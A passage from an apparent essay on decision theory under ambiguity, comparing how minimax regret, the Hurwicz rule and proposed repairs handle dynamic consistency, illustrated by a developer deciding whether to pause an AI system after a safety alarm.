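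The developer also fails Gauthier's condition in most cases. If it would otherwise have stopped, pausing leaves it at −7 instead of 0. If it would otherwise have scaled, its rule prefers scaling. It passes only if it would otherwise have used the device, because −7 is better than −10. The condition causes the most trouble when reassuring evidence is worth 12 instead of 20. In that version of the example, building is worthwhile only with resolve, because a developer that expected to scale would stop at the start. But once the alarm sounds, the developer is worse off than if it had stopped, so Gauthier's condition no longer requires it to pause. Knowing this in advance, it shouldn't build. Gauthier concedes that, because people deliberate from changing positions in time, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make one's life go best.

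### Positions between foresight and resolve

Most people can stick to a plan against some of their later preferences, but not all. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, defends foresight as a way for people who violate the independence principle to stay consistent. Rabinowicz also proposed a position between foresight and resoluteness, called wise choice. A wise chooser foresees their later choices but takes into account that adopting a plan can change what they will later prefer. They can then count on carrying out a plan if adopting it would change their preferences enough.

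In the pause example, the required change is small. If breaking the plan would bother the developer by more than 1 unit of payoff, it will prefer to pause after an alarm under either rule, and it can adopt the plan without any further resolve. If breaking the plan would bother it less than that, it should expect to scale after an alarm.

Jaffray describes the same middle ground as bargaining among a person's successive selves. Unlike rival players in a game, the selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other. He adds in his 1999 paper that a future self is only the part of the present mind that looks after that future moment, so the selves cannot bluff each other. They can agree to avoid dominated plans, which are plans for which some other plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

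His procedure starts by listing the undominated plans and deleting every choice that belongs to none of them. Each self, from last to first, then vetoes any plan that falls short of the best it could still get by more than a fixed tolerance. The earliest self picks from what is left. If the selves will tolerate any loss, however large, the result is the plan judged best at the start, but if they tolerate too little, they may veto every plan.

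This gives an odd result for the Hurwicz developer that skipped its safety test so that it would pause. The procedure deletes that plan because it is dominated. After an alarm, the later self would lose 1 by pausing, since pausing scores −7 and scaling scores −6. If its tolerance is at least 1, the developer follows its best plan, which is to run the test and pause on an alarm. If its tolerance is smaller, the later self vetoes the pause, and only plans that always scale remain. These score 2 and the deleted plan scored 2.5, so a little cooperation leaves the developer with a lower-scoring plan that never pauses.

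### Whether a past decision can bind

Brian Hedden rejects the idea that an earlier plan can make a later choice rational. In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), he holds that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions they can make at that moment. On this view, nobody can now decide on a whole sequence of future actions unless the present decision will bring them about, so it makes no sense to call a sequence rational or irrational.

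One of Hedden's examples, adapted from Parfit, is a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views who knows he will be right-wing by middle age. He can sign away \$50,000 to left-wing causes now, and at 60 he will be able to give \$50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to donate whatever his other self does, but he would rather neither donation took place than both. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither prisoner is irrational, and Hedden says the same of the nobleman at each age.

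*Time-slice rationality*, as *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines it, is the wider view that no fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how a person's attitudes or choices fit together over time. It weakens the arguments on both sides of the dispute about minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule. The developer that paid for a pause and then scaled made no irrational choice at either point, provided it had good grounds at the start for expecting to pause, so its sure loss does not discredit its rule. But the view does not support a resolute developer either. If the developer could have bound itself at the start, it should have done so, and if it did not, rationality does not require it to follow the old plan after the alarm.

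DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that intending one's later self to do something doesn't oblige that self to do it, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. One objection is that people often hold themselves to unwelcome plans, such as going to the gym. DiGiovanni replies that in such cases the earlier effort has made the plan more attractive to the later self, or nothing relevant has changed since the plan was made.

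The second half of this reply fits the Hurwicz developer badly but raises a different problem for the regret developer. For the Hurwicz developer, something relevant has changed, because the alarm has excluded a state. The regret developer switches to scaling as soon as it loses the option to stop, before any test and with its evidence and aims unchanged. DiGiovanni's case for treating earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers rests on their having different evidence, but the regret developer's earlier and later selves have the same evidence. If the view still holds, it must be because the present moment has special standing regardless of what the person knows. That is a stronger claim, and a defender of resolute choice can fairly reject it.

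### How far ahead the plan must reach

Resolute choice has another difficulty, even if plans can bind. The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* begins with a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson, who refused a bet with an even chance of winning \$200 or losing \$100 but said he would accept 100 such bets. The series has an expected gain of \$5,000 and less than a 0.5 per cent chance of a loss. The colleague seems reasonable, and a theory that allows for caution about single risks can explain both answers. Thoma shows this with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, under which the single bet is worth −25 and the series about 4,005.

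But people face many risky choices in a lifetime, and a resolute person plans for all the ones they expect, so a single bet is always part of a series. They should then accept the single bet too, and over a lifetime of small risks they will act almost like an expected utility maximiser. Thoma concludes that resolute choice removes the caution that made the alternative theory attractive. Letting people plan over whatever period they like would restore that caution, but the theory would then permit almost any choice and give little guidance.

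Thoma suggests that the problem is general, and it carries over to the Hurwicz rule, though with a different result. Suppose a chooser with an optimism index of 0.3 doesn't know the odds of Samuelson's bet. A single bet scores −10, so they refuse it. If they will have two chances to bet and will see the first result, they can plan to bet once and bet again only after a win. This plan has a best payoff of 400 and a worst of −100, so it scores 50 and they accept the first bet. If they win and apply the rule afresh, they will refuse the second bet, but a resolute chooser will keep to the plan and take it.

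A resolute chooser will accept worse bets when there are more chances to come. A bet that wins 10 or loses 100 scores −67 by itself. With 24 chances, the plan to keep betting until the first loss scores 2, so the resolute chooser starts. Each extra chance raises the plan's best case, in which every bet wins, while the worst case remains a loss on the first bet. An expected utility maximiser who thought the odds were even would reject this bet however many chances there were.

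A plan's starting point matters as much as its length. Suppose the developer in the pause example made its plan a year earlier, when the project could still have collapsed before any test, with a payoff of −18 for both building plans. Both plans then score 1 under the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5, and both have a largest regret of 18 under minimax regret. Both rules still favour building over stopping, but they are indifferent between pausing and scaling. A developer that is resolute about the earlier plan therefore need not pause, whereas one that is resolute about the later plan must. Resolute choice needs a way to determine which plan is binding, and neither rule supplies one.

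### When the plan did not foresee what happened

In the cases so far, the plan covered everything that happened. McClennen defines dynamic consistency for cases without unexpected information or mistakes, and a developer is not inconsistent if it reconsiders when something happens that its plan left out. Gauthier likewise allows people to change their minds with good reason. They may have misunderstood the original situation, the circumstances when they have to act may differ significantly from what they reasonably expected, or their values may have changed. He leaves the details for another occasion.

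Thinking again can mean two things, however. The developer can apply its rule to the new situation as if nothing had come before, or it can ask what it would have planned at the start had it known the new facts. Suppose it learns after the alarm that a pause will cost 10, not the 7 it had planned for. Either rule, applied afresh, favours scaling. But at the start, minimax regret favoured the plan to pause at any cost below 12, and the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5 did so at any cost below 16, so the developer would still have planned to pause under both rules. The second method is closer to the spirit of resolute choice, and under it the developer pauses.

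If the pause turns out to cost 13, the second method gives different answers under the two rules. A developer using minimax regret would have planned to scale, so it may now scale without contradicting its earlier self. A developer using the Hurwicz rule would still have planned to pause.

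## The view that the rules can be rebuilt to be consistent

A resolute developer pauses after an alarm even though its rule, applied again at that point, favours scaling. Some theorists would rather change the rule so that the choice it recommends after the alarm matches the original plan. Their proposals change the menu, the beliefs the chooser may hold, the way a plan's score builds up over stages, or the criterion itself. Under some of the rebuilt rules the developer plans the pause and carries it out, while under others it is consistent only because it never plans to pause.

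### Keeping lost options on the menu

The simplest change is to keep measuring regret against every option that was open at the start. Halpern and Leung show the effect with a simpler version of their exam problem. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. She enjoys playing, but if the exam is hard, she does much better than her classmates by studying on both days and much worse by not studying at all. The payoffs below fit their conditions.

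| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret at the start | Second day, lost option dropped | Second day, lost option kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 5 | 0 | 4 | | |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Play on both days | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, the student first plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the menu, the best possible payoff from a hard exam falls from 5 to 2, so playing again has the smaller regret and she puts off studying. If she keeps it on the menu, she studies as planned.

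Halpern and Leung prove that this always works when the chooser learns nothing between stages. With the same menu and no new information, each plan's regret stays the same, so the plan that was best at the start is still the best of those that remain.

They also show that a chooser who wants to rule out reversals has to keep taking lost options into account. Suppose there are two states, and the chooser can take one option immediately or go on to choose between payoffs of (1, 2) and (2.1, 1). If the immediate option pays (3, 0), the best plan is to go on and take (2.1, 1). If it pays (0, 3), the best plan is to go on and take (1, 2). A chooser who has gone on and forgotten the immediate option can't tell these two problems apart, so they will make the same choice in both and break one of the plans.

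In the pause example, after the alarm, a developer that keeps the option of stopping on its menu still has a regret of 16 from scaling and 11 from pausing, so it pauses. As the comparison with maximin showed, news alone cannot reverse a strict preference here if the developer uses no probabilities, but an initial tie can later become a preference.

Under this repair, options nobody would have chosen can determine what the developer does. Suppose the developer once turned down a contract that would have paid 0 after reassuring evidence, 12 in a false alarm and −30 in real danger. The contract's largest regret is 30, the worst of any option. But while it is on the menu, pausing in a false alarm has a regret of 19, and scaling's largest regret is still 16. The developer now plans to scale and does scale, so it is consistent, but its policy on alarms depends on a contract it rejected.

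One might want old options to count for less. Halpern and Leung suggest giving options different weights when calculating regret, and mention that recently lost options might deserve their own weight. If the weight shrinks with time, however, the reversal can return. Suppose the developer multiplies any regret relative to stopping by a weight $w$. After an alarm, the largest regret from scaling is the larger of $16w$ and 9, and the largest regret from pausing is 11. The developer therefore pauses only while $w$ is above 11/16, or about 0.69, so it would keep its promise to pause only if the alarm came early enough.

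### When news upsets a fixed menu

Most people who lack precise odds still think some odds are more reasonable than others. A developer like this might consider a set of plausible probability distributions and minimise its largest expected regret over that set. Keeping the menu of options fixed is then no longer enough to make its choices consistent over time.

Suppose the developer's staff are split between two views. Some think the system is probably risky, with a 0.5 probability of an alarm and 60 per cent of alarms being real. The others think it is probably fine, with a 0.1 probability of an alarm and only 10 per cent of alarms being real. The developer keeps the option to stop.

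| Expected regret | Always scale | Pause on alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, if the system is probably risky | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| At the start, if the system is probably fine | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| After an alarm, if the system is probably risky | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| After an alarm, if the system is probably fine | 1.6 | 10.6 |

At the start, the largest expected regret is 4.8 for scaling and 4.3 for pausing, so the developer plans to pause. After an alarm, it is 9.6 for scaling and 10.6 for pausing, so the developer scales. The optimists' worry about a needless pause hardly counts at first, because they think an alarm is unlikely. After the alarm, it counts in full, even though the alarm is evidence that the optimists were wrong.

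This developer updates each distribution separately and keeps them all, which is the most common method. Halpern and Leung point out that someone who does this with a coin of unknown bias may learn nothing from a hundred flips. They prefer to weight each distribution and lower the weight of those under which the news was unlikely. An alarm is five times as likely on the pessimists' view as on the optimists', so the optimists' weight falls from 1 to 0.2. The largest weighted regret is then 8.6 for pausing and 9.6 for scaling, so the developer pauses as planned.

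The weights do not prevent every reversal, though. In another version of the exam problem, the exam may also be short or long. The student gives full weight to the belief that it will be hard and short, and a weight of 0.6 to the belief that the other three combinations are equally likely. Studying on the second day has a regret of 1 if the exam is hard and short and 5 if it is easy and short. Playing has a regret of 3 if the exam is long. All the other regrets are zero.

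At the start, the largest weighted regret is 1 for the plan to study and 1.2 for the plan to play, so she plans to study. The figures become 1 and 0.6 if she then learns that the exam is hard, and 2.5 and 1.5 if she learns that it is easy. She prefers to play in both cases, so she knows in advance that she will drop her plan.

The inconsistency arises because she has to judge the whole plan by one distribution at a time at the start, but after the news she can judge each case by whichever belief is worst for it. Under the first belief, the exam can't be easy, so the regret of 5 that studying would bring in a short, easy exam doesn't count. Halpern and Leung's condition for consistency rules out this mismatch. It requires the regret at the start to equal the average of the largest regrets after each possible piece of news, weighted by whichever odds of the news make that average largest. Whether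 the two are equal depends on which distributions she admits.

### Restricting the beliefs

The condition on beliefs comes from Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, who studied choosers that rank options by their worst expected payoff. Take news that reveals which of two events, $E_1$ and $E_2$, has occurred. The chooser has a range of probabilities for $E_1$, a set $M_1$ of distributions to use if it occurs, and a set $M_2$ to use if $E_2$ occurs. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write the condition for this case as

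$$M=\{\alpha\mu_1+(1-\alpha)\mu_2:\ \underline{\alpha}\le\alpha\le\overline{\alpha},\ \mu_1\in M_1,\ \mu_2\in M_2\}.$$

A set $M$ of this form is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of an admitted probability for the news and an admitted belief about what follows it. Epstein and Schneider prove that choosers of this kind are dynamically consistent exactly when their sets are rectangular and they update each distribution separately.

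The two views about the AI system do not form a rectangular set. To make the set rectangular, the developer would have to add a hybrid view on which an alarm has a probability of 0.5 but only 10 per cent of alarms are real. On that view, the plan to pause has an expected regret of 5.3. The largest expected regret for always scaling is still 4.8, so the developer plans to scale and then scales. The reversal disappears because the developer no longer plans to pause, but that change depends on a view that nobody on the staff holds. People who think the system is dangerous tend to expect more alarms and also to take them more seriously, and a rectangular set cannot preserve that connection.

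Making the set of probabilities rectangular can even discard something the chooser knows. In Siniscalchi's urn of 90 balls, 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green. The chooser learns whether the ball drawn is green and, if it is not, bets on amber or blue. The chance that the ball is not green lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance that it is amber if it is not green. A rectangular set includes every combination of these chances, so the overall chance of amber ranges from 1/9 to 1, although the chooser knows it is 1/3.

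That makes the chooser consistent. The worst expected payoff of the plan to bet on blue falls from 2/3 to 0, below the 1/3 for the plan to bet on amber, so she plans to bet on amber and will still want to when the time comes. But to be consistent, she has to act as though she did not know that exactly 1/3 of the balls are amber, even though she can count the amber balls.

Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that a theorist who gives it up must add some assumption about how the chooser's successive selves settle their disagreements. They also point out that rectangularity places no limits on what the chooser believes, at each stage, about the next piece of news alone. Exactly one rectangular set fits any given collection of these stage-by-stage beliefs. This is more helpful to someone building a model from scratch than to someone who already has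 beliefs about the whole problem, and Halpern and Leung remark that real beliefs often fail to be rectangular.

Halpern and Leung extend rectangularity to weighted regret and show that, when lost options stay on the menu, a chooser needs it to satisfy their main consistency axiom. They credit Hayashi with a similar result for unweighted regret. Rectangularity also explains why plain minimax regret needed only a fixed menu. A developer that uses no probabilities in effect admits every distribution, and that set is rectangular because combining parts of two distributions gives another one in the set. The ties remain because some of those distributions assign an alarm zero probability, a case that Epstein and Schneider exclude.

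A set can be rectangular for one order of events and not for another. The set that includes the hybrid views is rectangular if the developer hears about the alarm first, but not if it can find out first whether the danger is real. Epstein and Schneider assume that the schedule of news is fixed in advance and does not depend on the chooser's actions. Halpern and Leung object that this leaves out many natural problems. AI testing is a clear example, because a developer gets test results only if it builds the system, and after a worrying result it will probably want tests that were not on the original schedule.

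Rectangularity helps choosers who look at the worst expected payoff or the largest expected regret, but Savochkin and colleagues find that consistency is possible in far fewer cases under another popular model, smooth ambiguity. Its chooser assigns odds to the possible odds and penalises options whose expected payoff varies a lot between them. If news arrives in two stages, this chooser can be both consistent and consequentialist when it is sure of the odds at one of the stages. Otherwise the penalty must take one special mathematical form, and the beliefs must meet a further condition.

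Siniscalchi summarizes the position by saying that a theorist can "essentially pick any two out of three ingredients": full generality about attitudes to unknown odds, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Requiring rectangularity gives up some of the generality, and keeping lost options on the menu gives up consequentialism.

### Judging one stage at a time

Rectangular beliefs do not make the Hurwicz rule consistent, as the two-asset example showed. Beissner and colleagues therefore change how the chooser scores a plan. Their chooser applies the rule at the last stage first, replaces that stage with its score, and applies the rule again one stage earlier. A plan's score at the start then depends on the same scores that will guide later choices, so the initial plan and the later choices cannot conflict.

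In the two-asset example, a chooser who follows the original rule scores each asset from all its final payoffs at once, and prefers X at the start but Y after either move. If the chooser instead scores X from its later values of 4 and 2, X is worth 3 at the start, against 3.15 for Y, so the chooser prefers Y throughout.

The same change removes the reversal in the pause example. With an index of 0.5, scaling scores −6 after an alarm and pausing scores −7. Averaging each with the 20 from reassuring evidence gives 7 for building and scaling and 6.5 for building and pausing. The developer intends to scale from the beginning, so it is consistent.

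The recursive developer is also bolder than a sophisticated developer, which foresees its own reversal. When reassuring evidence is worth only 12, the sophisticated developer stops at the start, because scaling whatever happens scores −2. The recursive developer judges the same course of action stage by stage, scores it 3, and builds. Its score is higher because it has already averaged the −16 from real danger with the 4 from a false alarm, so it uses only the result, −6, at the first stage.

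The effect can grow with the number of stages. Suppose a project must pass ten checkpoints. At each of the first nine, it either ends well, with a payoff of 20, or goes on to the next. At the tenth, it ends either well, with the same payoff, or in a catastrophe with a payoff of −1,000. The ordinary Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5 scores the project at −490. The recursive version halves the weight of the catastrophe at every checkpoint, so it scores the project at about 19 and prefers it to a certain payoff of 18. This is a serious defect for anyone who worries about a disaster at the end of a long series of small steps.

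The timing of the news also matters, even if nobody can act on it. Always scaling scores 7 if the developer hears about the alarm first and finds out later whether it was real, but 2 if it hears everything at once. A developer that had to commit before the test would therefore choose to scale in the first case and to pause in the second, though the payoffs are the same in both.

Beissner and colleagues show something similar when the stages become very short. The overall score is still a weighted average of a best case and a worst case, but the weight varies over time and between options, so a chooser's optimism index no longer describes their attitude to the whole plan. In the asset example, the recursive score implies a weight of about 0.44 on the best case for X and 0.5 for Y.

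In the special case of a symmetric range of beliefs, the recursive rule reduces to a simpler one. A chooser with an optimism index of 0.25 acts as if considering only the worst case, but over a range half as wide. By the same formula, the range shrinks to a single set of odds at an index of 0.5. Something similar happens in the two examples, where the scores of 3 and 3.15 for the assets, and of 7 and 6.5 in the pause example, are the expected payoffs at even odds. The developer adopted the Hurwicz rule to avoid naming a probability, but under the repaired rule it acts as if it had named one half.

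### A threshold in place of an index

Fargier and Guillaume drop the weighted average. They set a threshold that separates hazards from opportunities and propose two rules. The cautious rule judges a plan by its worst payoff if that payoff is a hazard, and by its best payoff if every outcome is at or above the threshold. The bold rule judges a plan by its best payoff if any outcome reaches the threshold, and by its worst if none does. Like the Hurwicz rule, both include maximin and its optimistic opposite as extreme cases. Both rules only require payoffs to be ranked, so they need no arithmetic.

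Suppose a developer uses the cautious rule with a threshold of −10. The plan to always scale might yield −16, which is a hazard, so it is worth −16. The plan to pause after an alarm yields −7 at worst, so the developer judges it by its best payoff, 20. Stopping is worth 0. The developer therefore builds, planning to pause. After an alarm, pausing is worth −7 and scaling −16, so it pauses. If pausing requires a preparation that lowers the payoff by 1, the developer still prepares, and uses the preparation after an alarm.

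This works for any threshold above −16 and up to −7. With a higher threshold, the cautious developer never builds. At −16 or below, no outcome in the table counts as a hazard, the two building plans tie at 20, and the developer scales after an alarm. The rule turns a limit on acceptable losses into a policy on pausing, which is close to how people talk about safety limits.

Fargier and Guillaume prove that both rules have weak monotonicity, which the Hurwicz rule lacks. So there is always a best plan whose later parts are still best when the chooser reaches them. The chooser can find it by working backwards and storing one number at each point in the tree, which keeps the calculation manageable. As with maximin, another plan may tie with it at the start and look worse later. Fargier and Guillaume find the bold rule less intuitive because it becomes careful only when no opportunity is left.

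Even the cautious rule makes strange choices. With a threshold of −10, it prefers a plan that pays 20 in one state and −9 in all the others to a certain payoff of 19, because both plans avoid hazards and so only their best payoffs count. The threshold also produces sudden jumps. The plan to pause is worth 20 if pausing loses exactly 10, but −10.1 if it loses 10.1, in which case the developer stops. The rule gives no guidance on where to set the threshold.

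### Odds that would justify the plan

Lim and Park approach the problem from statistics, where researchers often decide in advance how to act on each possible set of data. They look for a way of choosing after seeing the data that would support the plan made beforehand using minimax regret. They show that the least favourable odds described earlier provide one, since the planned action is still a best choice under those odds once the chooser updates them on the data.

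In the pause example, scaling and pausing have the same expected payoff of −7 under the updated odds. The developer can therefore keep its planned 30 per cent chance of scaling, but the expected payoffs give it no reason to.

These odds depend on the payoffs, so they are not a judgement about the AI system. If the payoff from reassuring evidence falls from 20 to 12, the least favourable chance of getting such evidence rises from 26 to 37 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Lim and Park therefore use the odds to test whether a plan is credible. It passes if a sensible person could hold the updated odds after seeing the data. If those odds are absurd, the person will probably abandon the plan.

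Their main example is a trial of two treatments with 1,100 patients. Of the 1,000 patients on the old treatment, 550 recover, and of the 100 on the new one, 99 do. The minimax regret rule adds the recoveries on the new treatment to the failures on the old one and adopts the new treatment if the total is more than half the number of patients. Here the total is 99 plus 450, or 549, and half the number of patients is 550. So the rule keeps the old treatment, even though 55 per cent of patients recovered on it and 99 per cent recovered on the new one.

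Any least favourable odds that support this choice put the true difference between the treatments at about 2.3 percentage points, but the data show a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. A doctor who saw these results could not reasonably act on such odds.

The example is extreme, since the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each patient to a group, and a fair coin would almost never put 1,000 of 1,100 patients in one group. But Lim and Park find milder cases in data from an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told half of them how many other men supported women working outside the home. They then let every man choose between a cash bonus and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Lim and Park divide the men into many overlapping subgroups. In 18 of these, minimax regret would withhold the information even though a standard statistical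 test favours giving it, at the 5 per cent level in two subgroups and at the 10 per cent level in the other 16.

In one subgroup, 30 men received the information and 7 of them signed up, while 16 did not receive it and 1 of them signed up. The rule adds the 7 to the 15 uninformed men who did not sign up. The total is 22, and it needed to be more than 23 for the rule to give out the information. In other subgroups, where more men were uninformed, the rule makes the opposite mistake and gives out information that seems to have reduced sign-ups.

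In these reversals, unlike the one in the pause example, the rule's original plan was mistaken and abandoning it is right. Resolute choice would make matters worse by holding a doctor to the old treatment.

### Averaging over the news

Lim and Park's own repair is a pair of criteria that start from the choice after the data. For each possible result $z$, the chooser decides which set $Q_z$ of odds they would then use. The chooser also assigns a probability $\mu(z)$ to each result. The regret version picks the plan $\delta$ that minimises

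$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\max_{\pi\in Q_z}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{regret of }\delta(z)\big],$$

and the payoff version does the same with worst expected payoffs, which it makes as large as possible. Because each result has its own separate term in the sum, the best plan overall is made up of the best choice after each result. Lim and Park also derive the criteria from axioms. Their chooser obeys the sure-thing principle for the results of the test but is free to violate it for the facts that the test leaves uncertain.

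The two versions give different results in the pause example. Suppose the developer considers every probability of real danger possible after an alarm. Under the regret version, scaling has a maximum regret of 9 and pausing has 11, so the developer scales, and it plans to do so from the start however likely it thinks an alarm is. Lim and Park measure regret only against actions still available after the data, so stopping is not part of the comparison.

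Under the payoff version, pausing after an alarm is worth −7 and scaling −16, so the developer plans to pause and does so if the alarm occurs. If the alarm has probability $p$, building is worth $20(1-p)-7p$, or $20-27p$, which beats stopping when $p$ is below about 0.74. Plain maximin would not build at all. Assigning a probability to the alarm, but not to the danger behind it, is enough to make a cautious developer build and then carry out its plan.

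The repair requires that probability, and people who chose these rules to avoid probabilities may not want to supply one. Lim and Park reply that beliefs about data are often easier to form than beliefs about the underlying facts. An economist who evaluates cash-transfer programmes may not know how to assign odds to every possible pattern of effects, but has seen the results of many earlier studies. A developer about to test a new kind of system has far less history to go on. Still, the probability of an alarm affects only the decision to build. After an alarm it makes no difference, because it multiplies the scores of pausing and scaling by the same amount.

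The sets $Q_z$ are harder to defend. Lim and Park let the chooser pick them by any method, such as taking every value inside a statistical confidence interval. This gives sensible results in the Saudi data, where the chooser gives out the information whenever the estimated effect is positive. But the criteria are consistent for any sets, including ones that treat an alarm as good news. A developer that decided in advance to believe every alarm false would plan to scale even if an alarm came, and would be consistent when it did so.

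## Where the views part, and what experiments show

A developer that decides in advance that every alarm is false is consistent, so consistency alone is not enough to choose among the four responses. The responses differ on three questions.

| Response | May lost options and excluded events count later? | Can an earlier plan bind the later chooser? | May a rule recommend refusing free information? |
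|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the rules | No | Makes no difference | No |
| Foresee the reversal | No | Only with an outside device | Yes |
| Keep to the plan | Yes | Yes | Never needs to |
| Rebuild the rules | Only in some repairs | Not needed | Only in some repairs |

### What may still count after the alarm

Critics of the rules answer that two developers with the same evidence, choices and payoffs should act alike, whatever options either had earlier. Defenders of resolute choice say that the developer judged its plan as a whole, and that removing the branches that did not happen changes what it is judging. If the critics are right, resolute choice fails, and so does the repair that keeps lost options on the menu. If the defenders are right, a premise of Hammond's theorem fails, and a sophisticated developer has no good reason to give up the plan it ranks first.

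Both sides assume that a chooser who is sensitive to unknown odds must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency, unless their beliefs have a special form. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict arises because theorists misstate dynamic consistency. In Hill's example, an investor examines a start-up whose only product is a drug in trials. She has solid evidence that the drug has a one-third chance of performing regularly, but does not know how the other two-thirds divide between good and bad performance. She compares four positions, with payoffs in millions of dollars.

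| Position | Regular | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| *g*₁ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| *f*₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *g*₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The investor judges each position by its worst expected payoff, which gives her the same preferences as Ellsberg's. She prefers *g*₁, which is worth 6.67 whatever the odds, to *f*₁, which may be worth only 3.33. She also prefers *f*₂, worth 3.33, to *g*₂, which may be worth nothing.

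Suppose that after the trials she learns only whether the performance was bad. The positions *f*₁ and *g*₁ pay different amounts only if it was not bad, so dynamic consistency requires her to prefer *g*₁ after learning that it was not. But once bad performance is excluded, *f*₁ pays the same as *f*₂ and *g*₁ the same as *g*₂, so consequentialism requires her to choose the same way in both pairs. Her original choices differed between the pairs, so she must break one of the two principles.

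Hill replies that the argument works only if she expects exactly those two reports, "bad" and "not bad". The company might also publish nothing, and if she allows for that, she has three contingencies. After "not bad" she prefers *f*₁, after no report she prefers *g*₁, and after "bad" she is indifferent, since both pay 10. Hill applies dynamic consistency only to the contingencies that the chooser envisages. If one option is at least as good as another in all of them, and better in some, she must prefer it now. Here she prefers *f*₁ in one contingency and *g*₁ in another, so the condition permits either preference at the start.

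To show that this can work, Hill gives the investor a two-thirds chance of no report and a chance of between 1/12 and 1/6 of a "bad" one. Her worst expected payoffs at the start are 5.28 for *g*₁ against 3.89 for *f*₁, and 2.78 for *f*₂ against 0 for *g*₂. She keeps Ellsberg's preferences, ignores excluded states and satisfies Hill's condition.

However, these beliefs no longer match her evidence, because they allow the chance of regular performance to be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.47, although she has solid evidence that it is one-third. Rectangular beliefs also failed to match the evidence of the chooser who knew that a third of the balls in the urn were amber.

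A critic can also change the story so that the company announces exactly what it will report. Hill replies that anyone who satisfies the condition and expects to hear only "bad" or "not bad" must have rectangular beliefs, which cannot produce Ellsberg's preferences. So an investor who has those preferences must be planning for some other set of reports, and an analyst who thinks she is inconsistent should recheck the model.

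This follows only if the investor is consistent, which is the point in dispute. She might believe the announcement and still keep Ellsberg's preferences, which would make her inconsistent by Hill's own standard. Hill does establish that critics have to show what a chooser expects to learn before they accuse her of inconsistency, and they have usually assumed it instead.

The argument gives little help to the Hurwicz developer in the pause example, which knows that its test will either raise an alarm or not. The two building plans tie if there is no alarm, and the rule prefers scaling if there is one. Hill's condition therefore requires the developer to prefer scaling at the start, but it prefers pausing. If the developer thought the test might return no result, the condition would permit this initial preference, because it would still rank the plans that way after getting no result. But it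 would still scale after an alarm. Nor does the argument help a developer that uses minimax regret, which reverses its preference because it has lost an option, not because of any news.

### Whether a plan can bind

Advocates of foresight say that after the alarm a developer can choose only among the actions then open to it, so its earlier plan is at best a forecast. Advocates of resolve say that people do carry out plans they no longer prefer, and so can do without a binding device. Resolute choice works only if a plan can bind later choices. If it can, foresight is good advice only for choosers who lack resolve, because it tells everyone else to give up their best plan needlessly. The rebuilt rules work either way, because the later chooser already wants to follow the plan.

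Bradley and Stefánsson argue that any defence of preferences like these depends on which kind of chooser is rational. The defence must give up dynamic consistency if rational choosers simply take whatever looks best at each moment, and consequentialism if they are resolute. They add that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. A sophisticated chooser can justifiably violate the independence principle only if consequentialism or another principle, *reduction*, fails. Reduction requires people to rank plans as they would rank one-off options with the same payoffs in every state.

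The recursive version of the Hurwicz rule gives up reduction, because its score for a plan depends on when the news arrives.

### Refusing free information

Critics hold that information can never hurt, because anyone who receives it can ignore it. Siniscalchi answered that a chooser who foresees that the information will reverse their preferences is not free to ignore it. If the critics are right, sophisticated choice is unacceptable under both minimax regret and Hurwicz rules, since each can lead a sophisticated chooser to pay to avoid information. The objection does not apply to resolute choice, because a chooser who will carry out the best plan can only gain from having more plans to choose from.

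Like sophisticated choice, the recursive Hurwicz rule can lead a chooser to avoid free information. Suppose the optimism index is 0.5 and an option pays 20 in one of three states and nothing in the other two. The option scores 10 if the chooser learns the state all at once. If the chooser first hears whether one particular losing state holds, the option is worth 0 after a yes and 10 after a no, so at the start it scores 5. The chooser would give up almost 5 to avoid this news, even with no decision to make. The cautious threshold rule avoids this problem because there is always a best plan that the chooser will carry out, and information can only add to the plans available.

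Hill defends people who dislike unknown odds by denying that the information they refuse is free. Suppose the investor is choosing between *f*₁ and *g*₁ and can first find out whether the performance is bad. If she declines, she takes *g*₁. If she accepts and learns that the performance is not bad, she takes *f*₁. She judges both courses by her present beliefs, prefers *g*₁, and declines.

According to Hill, a chooser should judge each option by the beliefs she would have just after choosing it, which can differ between options. An owner deciding whether to insure a building should likewise judge insurance by the probability of damage with it, which may be higher than without it. Hill then proves that a consistent chooser of this kind never refuses information if accepting it would leave her with the same set of probabilities as declining it, or a smaller set within that one. She may refuse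 only when accepting would mean losing other information that she expected to receive.

In Hill's example, the investor already expects to learn whether performance is regular. She never does worse by accepting a report on bad performance in addition to this news, but she may do worse if the report would replace the news and she is unsure how likely a "bad" report is. With a choice between *f*₂ and *g*₂, she can expect at least 3.33 if she declines the replacement and only 1.33 if she accepts it.

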